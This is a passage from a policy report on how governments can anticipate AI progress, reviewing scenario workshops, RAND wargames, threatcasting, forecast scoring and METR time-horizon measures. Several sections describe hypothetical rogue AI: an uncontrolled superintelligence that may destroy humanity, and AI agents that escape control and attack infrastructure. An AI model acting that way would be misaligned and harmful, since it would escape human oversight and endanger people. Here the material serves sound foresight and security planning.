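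Scanning can contribute to lists of dangers such as the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023), published by Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. The office's intelligence assessment staff consulted academics, companies, other departments and Five Eyes partners for the inventory. They thought unexpected leaps in AI capability were likely and would lead to strategic surprise. The warning was reasonable, but a minister could not tell from it which leap to prepare for, or when.

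A Delphi survey could help estimate the date. An organiser might ask 20 specialists, separately, for the year in which AI will do most of the research in the rival's leading laboratory. The organiser then circulates the answers and reasons without names, so that a famous professor's opinion carries no extra weight, and lets everyone revise their answer. The first answers might range from 2027 to 2045, then narrow to between 2029 and 2038 in the second round because several specialists had forgotten that the rival is short of chips.

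The narrower range may still be wrong, since people also move towards the middle to avoid standing out. Any remaining disagreement can be more useful to an agency than the average. If the specialists are still divided over how many chips the rival has, collectors know to look for evidence of that number.

### The Ottawa scenario workshop

Scenario planners usually pick the uncertainties that matter most, combine their possible outcomes and describe a few of the resulting futures in detail. They then check how a policy would fare in each. Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight organisation, describes four such futures in *Foresight on AI* (2026) and offers them as tools for questioning assumptions, not as predictions.

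On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office held a one-day scenario workshop on AI and national security in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The organisers sent them a background paper beforehand. As Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain, it used three variables:

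- The first is how far AI capabilities advance by 2030. Progress could stall, reach a plateau, continue fast, accelerate to AGI or grow exponentially to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human proficiency across most or all cognitive capabilities.
- The second is whether people can reliably control the most advanced systems.
- The third is how many developers are at the frontier: many, a few close rivals, or one with an unassailable lead.

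Five capability paths, two levels of control and three groupings of developers give 30 combinations, and the organisers developed five of these into scenarios for 2030. In "AI Stall", models are barely more capable than today's but more reliable and much more widespread, so most of the danger comes from misuse. In "Precarious Precipice", AI outperforms people at many tasks but falls short of AGI, and countries must choose between falling behind and depending too heavily on machines. In "Hypercompetition", there are two or more controllable superintelligences, and their owners might go to war. In "Hyperpower", one company or state controls the only superintelligence and could impose a lasting tyranny. In "Rogue ASI", nobody controls the superintelligence, and it may destroy humanity.

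The organisers mostly chose extreme cases because they considered these the most challenging and neglected. They treated a plateau and fast progress as nearly the same, since nobody living through a plateau could be sure it would last. They left out the path that ends at AGI because they expect AGI to be brief, since the owner of one human-level system could run many copies at high speed and soon reach superintelligence. They doubt that people could control a superintelligence on such a short schedule, but they included two scenarios in which people do because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that even a five per cent chance of AGI or ASI within five years would oblige governments to prepare.

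Three of the five scenarios therefore include superintelligence by 2030, but that proportion does not show how likely it is. The scenarios are also less useful for answering the minister's question because the organisers left out AGI, and with it most of the period when automated AI research matters most for warning. In that period, a rival has begun to speed up but has not yet reached superintelligence, so other governments might still respond.

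Workshop participants discussed seven versions of the future. The organisers had split "Hypercompetition" according to whether companies or states owned the systems, and "Hyperpower" according to whether the owner was American or Chinese. The Chinese version of "Hyperpower" comes closest to the minister's question. Participants found no benefits in it, and some called it the worst thing that could possibly happen. They were much less worried about an American superintelligence because they saw the United States as an ally, so this part of the discussion shows more about their loyalties than about AI. When someone asked what Canada should do if American politics changed the alliance, some replied that it should hope to be on Washington's good side.

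The group's discussion was more useful on how the world would find out about a Chinese superintelligence. China might demonstrate it openly, as states demonstrate nuclear weapons through exercises, or keep it secret. If it were secret, other countries would see only indirect signs, such as Chinese dominance in trade, technology and medical breakthroughs. By then it could be too late to respond. The group wanted ways to detect earlier signs, but the published account does not include any.

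The group with the American version named nuclear war as the main risk, because an adversary might strike before the gap in power grew too wide. It also thought the mere belief that someone had a superintelligence could start a conflict. If so, an agency that wrongly reported a rival's breakthrough could help cause a war.

Participants discussing "AI Stall" thought the spread of existing AI would transform national security even without further technical progress. The "Rogue ASI" group considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation. It concluded that the priority was to use international agreements to stop anyone from creating such a system.

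Participants repeatedly discussed warning in the closing session. They wanted international monitoring of AI capabilities, objective measures, and responses prepared for when a measure crossed a threshold. They also suggested protection for whistleblowers, a government "AI mission office", and treating some AI laboratories as critical infrastructure so that they could share information about national security. One participant noticed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors controlled superintelligence.

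The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or ASI within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide the policies into "no regrets" actions, which would help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Planners would normally start with the no regrets actions and keep the bets ready, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend starting on both at once because AI could advance suddenly.

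Readers cannot easily tell how much of this the officials themselves believed. The report attributes to participants a recommendation to prevent anyone from building AGI or ASI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. The participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids identifying speakers, so readers cannot know whether that idea came from an intelligence officer or an AI researcher. The final text also may not reflect the views of everyone who attended.

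### RAND's crisis exercises

In a wargame, people play the decision-makers in an imagined conflict and deal with the results of their choices. In the fullest form, an opposing team plays the enemy. RAND has run hundreds of simulations of a simpler kind, called "Day After AGI", according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

In the exercise that *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. They usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, and they recommend a response. In a second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they have to reconsider. Note-takers record the judgments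 their arguments depended on, and the capabilities and plans that participants wished they had.

"Two Moonshots" is the RAND scenario closest to the minister's question. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a separate report in the same series, summarises six runs of the scenario. Participants first learned from US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed it had crossed a threshold amounting to AGI and asked for government support.

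Participants first had to decide whether a 12-month programme was realistic and whether the company had really built AGI. They also disagreed about what China would gain by building AGI first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about AI safety would have given up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

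The whole argument depended on whether a lead in AGI would last. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly. Analysts could start that assessment before any crisis, for instance by studying how long competitors take to copy a new model and how much a chip shortage would delay them.

In "Robot Insurgency", which Smith and colleagues ran four times starting in spring 2025, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants do not know who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

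Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former US government officials, including seven who had served at the most senior level. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while the third had only one among its 12 members.

Identifying the attacker was the main problem. Participants said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should move forces to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks, and it could hardly do both. Until they knew who was responsible, participants could agree on measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They also wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly,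 but many noted that most people with the skills to do this work for private companies.

These findings are useful to an intelligence agency because they show which facts leaders would ask for first. They are much weaker evidence about what a rival would do, because RAND writes both turns in advance and Smith and colleagues describe no team that plays China. If participants in "Two Moonshots" proposed sabotaging the Chinese programme, nobody would be assigned to respond by hiding the programme, speeding it up or retaliating.

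### Turning the question into a forecast

A forecaster needs a question that somebody will later be able to answer yes or no, which means settling the date, the threshold and the judge in advance. The minister's question has none of these. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, suggest a threshold that could help. They would have planners reconsider their assumptions if AI systems had substantially automated more than 50 per cent of AI research. A forecasting question could use the same figure:

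> By 31 December 2028, will a panel of three named reviewers conclude that AI systems do more than half of the research work at a developer based in the rival state, and that no developer based elsewhere reached that level earlier?

The organisers would still have to define "research work", perhaps as the hours that skilled staff would otherwise have needed. They would also have to give the reviewers access to secret evidence, because the rival may announce nothing. Even then, a "no" in 2028 might just mean that nobody had detected the change.

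Splitting the question in two makes it easier to answer. Suppose an analyst sees a 40 per cent chance that any developer in the world passes the threshold by the deadline. If one does, she sees a 25 per cent chance that the rival passes it first. Her forecast is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 10 per cent, which is "very unlikely" on the American scale. A colleague who disagrees can then say whether he disputes her estimate of the speed of AI progress or of the rival's position.

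After the deadline, the organisers can score her with a formula that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the common form of the Brier score is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.)

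If the rival does not get there first, the analyst scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01. If it does, she scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. A colleague who had said 40 per cent would score 0.16 in the first case, a little worse than she does, and 0.36 in the second, which is much better. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25.

The squaring also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the analyst believes the chance is 10 per cent and says so, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she rounds down to zero to sound more certain, it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10, which is worse. Any other departure from her belief also raises her expected score.

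Agencies cannot tell from one result whether an analyst is skilled or lucky. An analyst who gave an event a 10 per cent chance may have been right even if it happened, because such events happen one time in ten. A rival can automate AI research first only once, so agencies would have to score analysts on many smaller questions along the way, such as whether the rival's leading laboratory will release a model of a certain ability by June.

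Even a good probability may not help the minister decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, because decision-makers can learn little from a 20 per cent chance of an event about whether their own actions would change it. An agency might ask how likely the rival is to get there first if the government keeps its limits on chip exports, and how likely if it lifts them.

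Only one of those conditions will come true, so only one of the forecasts can be scored. The difference between the forecasts can also misrepresent the effect of lifting the limits. A government might lift them because it has learned that the rival is far behind. The forecast for lifted limits could then be lower, even though more chips would help the rival.

### What threatcasting adds and what it lacks

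A threatcasting group might set the minister's question in 2036 and begin with Ana, who runs a water company's control room in Portugal. The rival's automated laboratories have spent a year producing AI that finds flaws in software. Ana's pumps keep failing because attackers break in faster than her supplier can send fixes. To finish the story, the group has to decide whether anyone on her shift still knows how to run the pumps by hand.

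The Ottawa scenarios cover superpowers, companies and the whole of humanity, and a planner could read all five without thinking about manual pumps. Ana's story leads directly to a gate, a government requirement that water companies keep manual controls and train staff to use them. It could also lead to a flag, such as the rival's largest state laboratory doubling its computing capacity within 12 months while cutting its research staff by a third. That could have an innocent explanation, such as staff moving to another laboratory, but it would have given the Ottawa group that wanted early signs of a Chinese superintelligence something to look for.

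RAND's participants also listed useful preparations, but their exercise began with the crisis already under way and was set only 12 to 18 months ahead. RAND chose that short interval because AI improves so quickly. Threatcasting looks ten years ahead, which leaves more time to build things like manual controls but makes predictions about the technology much less certain.

A threatcasting group does not have to estimate how likely the story of Ana's day is. The minister therefore could not tell from it whether to spend money on water pumps or on something else, and the agency could not score the group's accuracy afterwards. One remedy would be to give each flag to forecasters as a separate question, because the laboratory's staff and computing capacity would be much easier to forecast and check than the whole story.

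The group also retells the story from the adversary's side, but the same people write both parts, and the adversary cannot respond after the group has chosen its gates. If water companies restored manual controls, for example, an attacker might instead target the factories that supply their chemicals. A separate opposing team in a wargame could find this option within an hour, and would have good reason to look for it.

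### Is threatcasting a new method?

Vanatta and Johnson present threatcasting as a new foresight tool that draws on futures studies and military thinking, but most of its parts are older. It borrows from Delphi and backcasting, and its flags closely resemble the indicators that American analysts already have to name. Barnett and colleagues trace the use of scenarios to military planning and other fields in the 1950s, and they treat science fiction prototyping, the storytelling part of threatcasting, as one of several forms of scenario building. They also note that scenario methods go by many names and share no agreed terminology, so threatcasting's unfamiliar name is weak evidence that the method is new.

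RAND's exercises are an even closer precedent. In some runs, after dealing with the crisis, participants work backwards to ask what could have prevented it or reduced the harm, much like looking for gates. Smith and colleagues say they drew on RAND's earlier "Day After" method. They refer readers to a 2003 RAND book for a fuller account, which predates threatcasting by four years.

The case for calling threatcasting new is that it combines its parts in a new way. The Ottawa organisers used judgment to choose five combinations out of 30, while threatcasting groups make much of the choice by rolling dice. A scenario workshop can end with a list of policies, whereas a threatcasting workbook has spaces for both gates and flags. The fixed sequence also allows an organisation to repeat the exercise with new people and compare the results. These features improve the procedure, but they do not give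 analysts a new way to find out what is true about the future.

An agency can therefore borrow the useful parts of threatcasting without adopting the whole method. It could spend an hour identifying gates and flags at the end of a scenario workshop, or give a finished threatcasting story to an opposing team to test its gates. To find out whether the full method is worth its months of analysis, the agency could put the minister's question to two similar groups, one using threatcasting and the other an ordinary scenario workshop followed by backcasting. Analysts could then judge how many of each group's warning signs they would be able to track, without knowing which group had written them.

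## How well scenarios and forecasts have anticipated AI

At West Point in August 2016, the Army's threatcasters imagined the year 2026, and in Arizona the following year they imagined 2027. Much of what they wrote can now be compared with events. AI 2027, a more recent scenario, includes predictions for 2025 that its writers have since graded, and results are also available for some expert panels.

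### The threatcasts of 2016 and 2017

Johnson's *A Widening Attack Plain* reports 14 futures and 24 flags from the West Point workshop and groups the dangers into two broad threats. In the "War on Reality", attackers corrupt the data that automated systems depend on. In "Efficiency is Easy to Hack", they learn what a system is designed to maximise and use that against its owners. In one story, about smart refrigerators, a logistics AI delivers milk first because it is more profitable, while spare parts for a port's broken radiation scanners wait in a warehouse.

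The grades below are this report's own judgments, not Johnson's or another source's. They are based on well-known public events up to October 2026, not on a systematic search of the record. "Occurred" means every essential part of the prediction has come true.

| Threat or flag | Workshop | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers disrupt automated supply chains through a weak link | 2016 | Occurred | In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from a small Ukrainian software firm and crippled the shipping company Maersk |
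| An election hack damages legitimacy or national prestige | 2016 | Occurred | Russian hackers stole and leaked Democratic Party emails during the 2016 US campaign |
| The United States reverses net neutrality, the rule that internet providers treat all traffic equally | 2016 | Occurred | The federal regulator voted to repeal the rule in December 2017 |
| The European Union's privacy laws disappear | 2016 | Not occurred | A stricter law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in May 2018 |
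| Machines kill autonomously in both war and policing | 2016 | Not occurred | UN investigators described a possible battlefield case in Libya in 2020, but there is no well-known police case |
| Adversaries use AI to find compromising material and blackmail people into working for them | 2017 | Not occurred so far | Criminals used AI in an extortion campaign in 2025, but they wanted money |
| AI weapons factories are nearly impossible to identify from outside | 2017 | Too vague to judge | The answer depends on the kind of AI |
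| AI carelessly destabilises national security | 2017 | Too vague to judge | The workshop set no measure of destabilisation |

The supply-chain threat was the best of the successful forecasts. Sharon Rice, a supply-chain specialist who spoke at the 2016 workshop, warned that one small business could bring down a whole system, and the NotPetya attack largely matched her warning ten months later. Rice was extending a known pattern, since hackers had already broken into the retailer Target through a heating and ventilation contractor. The NotPetya attackers also destroyed data rather than tricking an automated system into working against its owner, which was the newer part of Johnson's threat.

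The election flag deserves much less credit. The leaks had begun before the workshop, and Johnson illustrates the flag with a news story from 30 December 2016, so the flag had appeared before he finished writing. The net neutrality flag was a real prediction, but it failed another of the method's tests, Johnson's claim that once a flag appears "there is no going back", because the regulator restored the rule in 2024. A court struck it down again in January 2025.

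Many of the flags, or warning signs, closely follow the news of summer 2016. In July, Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot, and Johnson cites an article about it under the flag on autonomous killing. Pokémon Go, a mobile game released the same month, has its own flag, in which hackers steal players' data. The possible collapse of the European Union appears weeks after Britain voted to leave it. Participants were supposed to look ten years ahead to free themselves from the present, but the flags suggest they only partly managed it.

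None of the 24 flags describes an AI system that can hold a conversation or write software, although such systems now dominate the field. In his talk at the workshop, Johnson described "sentient tools" that would understand their users and communicate better as a result, an idea close to today's AI assistants. The participants did not turn this idea into a flag, so an analyst who tracked only the flags would have missed it.

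Johnson and colleagues came closer in 2017. They complained that researchers were arguing about superintelligence and killer robots while neglecting simpler AI weapons, particularly ones that criminals or hostile states could use to spy on people inside companies. They suggested that an AI might gather damaging facts about someone, contact the person by itself and demand an act of betrayal instead of a ransom. The extortion campaign of August 2025, which Gabbard described to senators, included much of this but no demand for betrayal. The workshop's target year is 2027, so the full prediction could still come true by then.

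Their AI weapons factory scenario is harder to assess. They argued that a nuclear programme needs plutonium, centrifuges and physicists, whereas AI weapons need so few raw materials that the factory could be anywhere. This is true of a small program that steers a drone, but frontier models need enormous numbers of advanced chips from a few suppliers. An analyst who believed the argument in 2017 might have stopped looking for physical evidence just as it was becoming more useful.

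These grades are not a success rate, because another grader could have chosen eight different items and the threatcasters gave no probabilities to score. A threat may also fail to appear because someone prevented it, which is the purpose of the gates. Vanatta and Johnson suggest checking whether the nearest flag appeared on schedule and whether any action defenders took worked. But Johnson did not date the 24 flags, so nobody can tell whether any of them was late.

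### AI 2027

AI 2027 is easier to check because it gives dates and numbers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, published the scenario in April 2025. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over programming and then research, leading to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project (2026) concludes that measurable progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

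The graders estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier for each of 15 numerical predictions. A multiplier of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI models can fix real software faults, was 72 per cent at the start. The scenario's prediction for mid-2025 was 85 per cent, but the actual score was 74.5 per cent. The score therefore rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, and the simplest calculation gives a multiplier of 2.5 ÷ 13, or about 0.19.

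The graders then grouped the predictions into categories and averaged across the categories, which gave figures between 58 and 66 per cent. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The difference arises because seven of the 15 are about compute, and the category average counts those seven as one category. If all seven were exactly on pace and the other eight, spread over four categories, ran at half pace, the individual average would be (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 15, or 73 per cent. The category average would be (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5, or 60 per cent.

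The AI Futures Project prefers the category average, 65 per cent, because it cares more about what AI can do than about how much compute goes into it. That choice is sensible and not self-serving, since the project could have reported 75 or 84 per cent instead. But a minister who is given the 65 per cent figure should also know that the same predictions can support these higher ones.

Some individual grades depend on similar choices. The length of coding task that AI models can complete, known as their time horizon, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central projection from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The group also marked itself down on how much AI speeds up software research. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that it had set the starting level too high, before a trial found that AI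 tools slowed experienced programmers down. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so the low grade reflects the starting level more than the rate of improvement.

The scenario's financial predictions had mixed results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than in June as predicted. In a later exchange on Second Thoughts, someone who appears to be one of the scenario's authors wrote that revenue was now further ahead of the predictions and that valuation had roughly caught up.

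Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace. AI agents appeared and impressed people in demonstrations but struggled to gain widespread use. The scenario overestimated the leading company's advantage over its rivals, putting it at three to nine months when it was closer to zero to two months. The graders admit that some of their correct statements were already true when they wrote them.

If everything continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the group put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Its members' own forecasts have moved about as well. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, only three months after the previous estimate.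 (The lead author of AI 2027, he defines the milestone as the point at which a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.)

The 2025 grades also cover the part of the scenario that was easiest to predict, because it was only months ahead and could be extrapolated from known trends. A government cares more about whether automated research would lead to superintelligence within about a year, and accurate forecasts of 2025 revenue are weak evidence on that question.

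One bad assumption spoiled a careful earlier model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to a review by Scott Alexander that a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how much compute a dollar would buy. But she estimated that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when the real figure was about 200 per cent. She had relied mainly on a study of an easy image-recognition task, where progress was slower than at the frontier.

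### Expert panels and public forecasts

Panels have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies long-range forecasts, questioned AI specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that score in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score would be about 0.96 and the specialists' about 0.83, where 1 is the worst possible. The specialists did better, but neither forecast would have given a government much warning.

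Some forecasters overestimated AI's technical progress in 2025 and underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, but it reached 81. They also predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual combined revenue. Because the errors ran in both directions, an agency cannot correct expert forecasts simply by moving every date earlier.

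The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, made 69 one-year predictions from 2018 to 2025. It graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, a success rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for the partly correct ones. The report chose and graded its own predictions, and a bold prediction that fails can be more useful than a safe one that succeeds. Still, the figures suggest how uncertain even the next 12 months can be to people who follow AI closely.

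Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI, but changes in them are informative. Sarma and colleagues report on a large survey of AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. The median date moved 13 years closer between surveys a year apart, to 2047. The date for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, moved from 2164 to 2116. That is still 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence, although the two concepts sound similar. Rewording a question can shift the answer by another 10 to 15 years.

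Forecasts on the website Metaculus have changed even more. Sarma and colleagues describe its forecasts for weaker and stronger forms of AGI as moving from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. Part of that shift was probably a response to real progress, but a minister who had relied on the earlier forecasts would have expected decades to prepare.

*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both groups on the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel also expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. New evidence should change forecasts, but a forecaster who has used all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If a panel keeps revising towards greater impact, it may be responding too slowly to evidence it already has.

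### Gaps in forecasting AGI

Sarma and colleagues call the methods for forecasting AGI immature. Too few forecasting questions have been resolved to show whether events given a 20 per cent chance happen about a fifth of the time. Developers can tune AI models to the tests used to measure progress, and models often reach the ceiling of leading tests within two years. Outsiders cannot continuously observe what the newest models can do, and nobody independently validates the most influential forecasting models.

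Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, and critics to challenge the main assumptions of influential models. An independent reviewer of Cotra's model might have questioned the 30 per cent figure before it influenced anyone's plans. Under the same standard, someone other than the AI Futures Project would grade AI 2027, because the group, though open about its errors, also decides what counts as an error.

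They also recommend bringing in economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, because most current forecasts come from a narrow set of methods. They find it encouraging that surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because people who answer surveys and bet in markets can read the compute models, so errors in those models may spread to the other methods.

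People in the same organisations with the same data still disagree about when AGI will arrive, and better definitions will not settle all of their disagreements. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for several futures while the debate continues. Military planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

### When detail makes a story more convincing

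The main objection to scenarios is that added detail can make a story seem more likely while making it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this error in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

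In symbols, for any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations, and their average was 0.47 per cent. The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations, which made the less probable event seem more than three times as likely.

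Threatcasting is particularly prone to this error. Gill's friendship with the university president explains why the engineers move abroad, and the host country's ambitions explain why it wants their software. Each explanation makes the next event easier to believe. A reader could finish the story more worried about robot armies than about a simple theft of software, even though the theft would require far fewer coincidences.

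In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about heart attacks among men, the share of respondents who made this error fell from about two thirds to a quarter when they had to count cases among 100 men instead of estimating percentages. An agency could similarly ask analysts in how many of 100 possible futures Gill's engineers move abroad, and in how many of those the host government then builds an army.

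Supporters of scenarios reasonably argue that a scenario succeeds if it makes someone notice a danger they would otherwise have ignored, even if the story doesn't come true. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, accepts in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true than specific ones. He still thinks working through a specific future, even an unlikely one, is valuable because it produces definite hypotheses. Schelling had a similar worry about Pearl Harbor, that officials had been watching only the dangers they already knew.

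This justifies using scenarios to decide what to investigate, but not to divide a budget, because people can imagine far more disasters than any government can prepare for, and somebody has to judge which are more likely. The reply also depends on scenarios widening attention. In 2016 they did so only partly, because the participants took many of their warning signs from that summer's headlines.

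### Does threatcasting improve decisions?

In their account of the method, Vanatta and Johnson report no controlled test of whether threatcasting improves leaders' decisions. Companies funded projects after Cisco's two-day workshop in 2017, but those projects cannot show whether the method improved decisions, because there was no comparison group of executives who attended the same workshop without the comic.

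Vanatta and Johnson propose checking the stories with a program that would search the internet for flags and compare their dates with the threatcasters' timeline. They also describe a thesis by Nolan Hedglin, a West Point cadet, who began a computer simulation of the refrigerator story with attackers, defenders, users and devices as separate agents. Such a simulation could show whether a gate would stop the attack if the story's assumptions were right, but not whether the story had led anyone to neglect a more serious threat.

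An agency could test threatcasting directly and fairly cheaply by randomly assigning 60 analysts either to a threatcasting workshop or to two days of reading on the same subject. Six months later, it could give them all the same file of several hundred real and invented reports, including a few signs of a developing threat that neither group had studied. If the workshop group found more of those signs without raising more false alarms, the agency would have evidence that threatcasting usefully widens analysts' attention.

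## Measuring AI progress from tests and public evidence

Analysts cannot check a flag or score a forecast without current measurements of AI. Some of this evidence is public, including company accounts, test results, developers' reports on their own research, and figures on how businesses use AI. In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, tells policymakers to ask whether evidence about a danger will arrive before it is too late to change course. A crude measure that gives two years' notice may therefore be more useful to a government than an exact one that gives only two weeks' notice.

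### Four kinds of indicator

| Indicator | Examples | Rough lead before a strategic effect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chips, data centres, electricity, spending | One to three years | A developer may waste its compute or use it to serve customers |
| Capabilities | Test scores, time horizons | Months to about two years | Tests favour tasks whose answers a program can check |
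| Use in AI research | Share of research tasks that AI completes, speed of model improvement | Months, perhaps less | Companies choose what to publish |
| Wider deployment | Revenue, adoption by businesses and armed forces | Little or none | Slow adoption can hide what AI is already able to do |

The lead times are estimates based on how long each step takes, because AI has not yet caused a strategic change to check them against. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, for example, while training a model takes months. The lead time from AI's use in research could shrink, since each improvement might bring the next one sooner.

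Inputs give the earliest notice, and an analyst can convert them into an estimate of the compute behind a model:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed. The training run would use about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010.

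A developer's total compute does not show how the developer is using it. In August 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week the computing capacity assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the capacity they lost. An outsider who measured only the total would have seen almost no change.

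Deployment figures, such as revenue, are the last evidence of AI progress to appear. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 showed that customers found its models useful, but a developer may have a dangerous capability in its laboratory long before any customer pays for it. Analysts therefore need to measure the models themselves to get early warning.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, produces the best-known measure of this kind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent should succeed at a stated rate. METR works it out in five steps:

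1. It collects software tasks of very different lengths. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original set ran from single steps lasting a second to research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours.
2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. The AI model attempts each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It works through a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and see the results.
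4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
5. It finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50 per cent and 80 per cent.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

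tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted on the day that METR's first results for GPT-5 were time horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent reliability and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. From those two points, b is about 0.81. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 66 per cent chance of success on a one-hour task and a 26 per cent chance on an eight-hour one. It reaches 99 per cent only for tasks of about 30 seconds, though METR's data provide little evidence about that end of the curve.

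A model with a two-hour time horizon fails half of the two-hour tasks and some of the shorter ones, so the figure does not mean that it can replace a person for two hours. A criminal who can try a thousand times may not mind that failure rate, but an army that needs a system to work on the first attempt should look at the time horizon at a success rate of 80 per cent or higher.

### How the start date changes the trend

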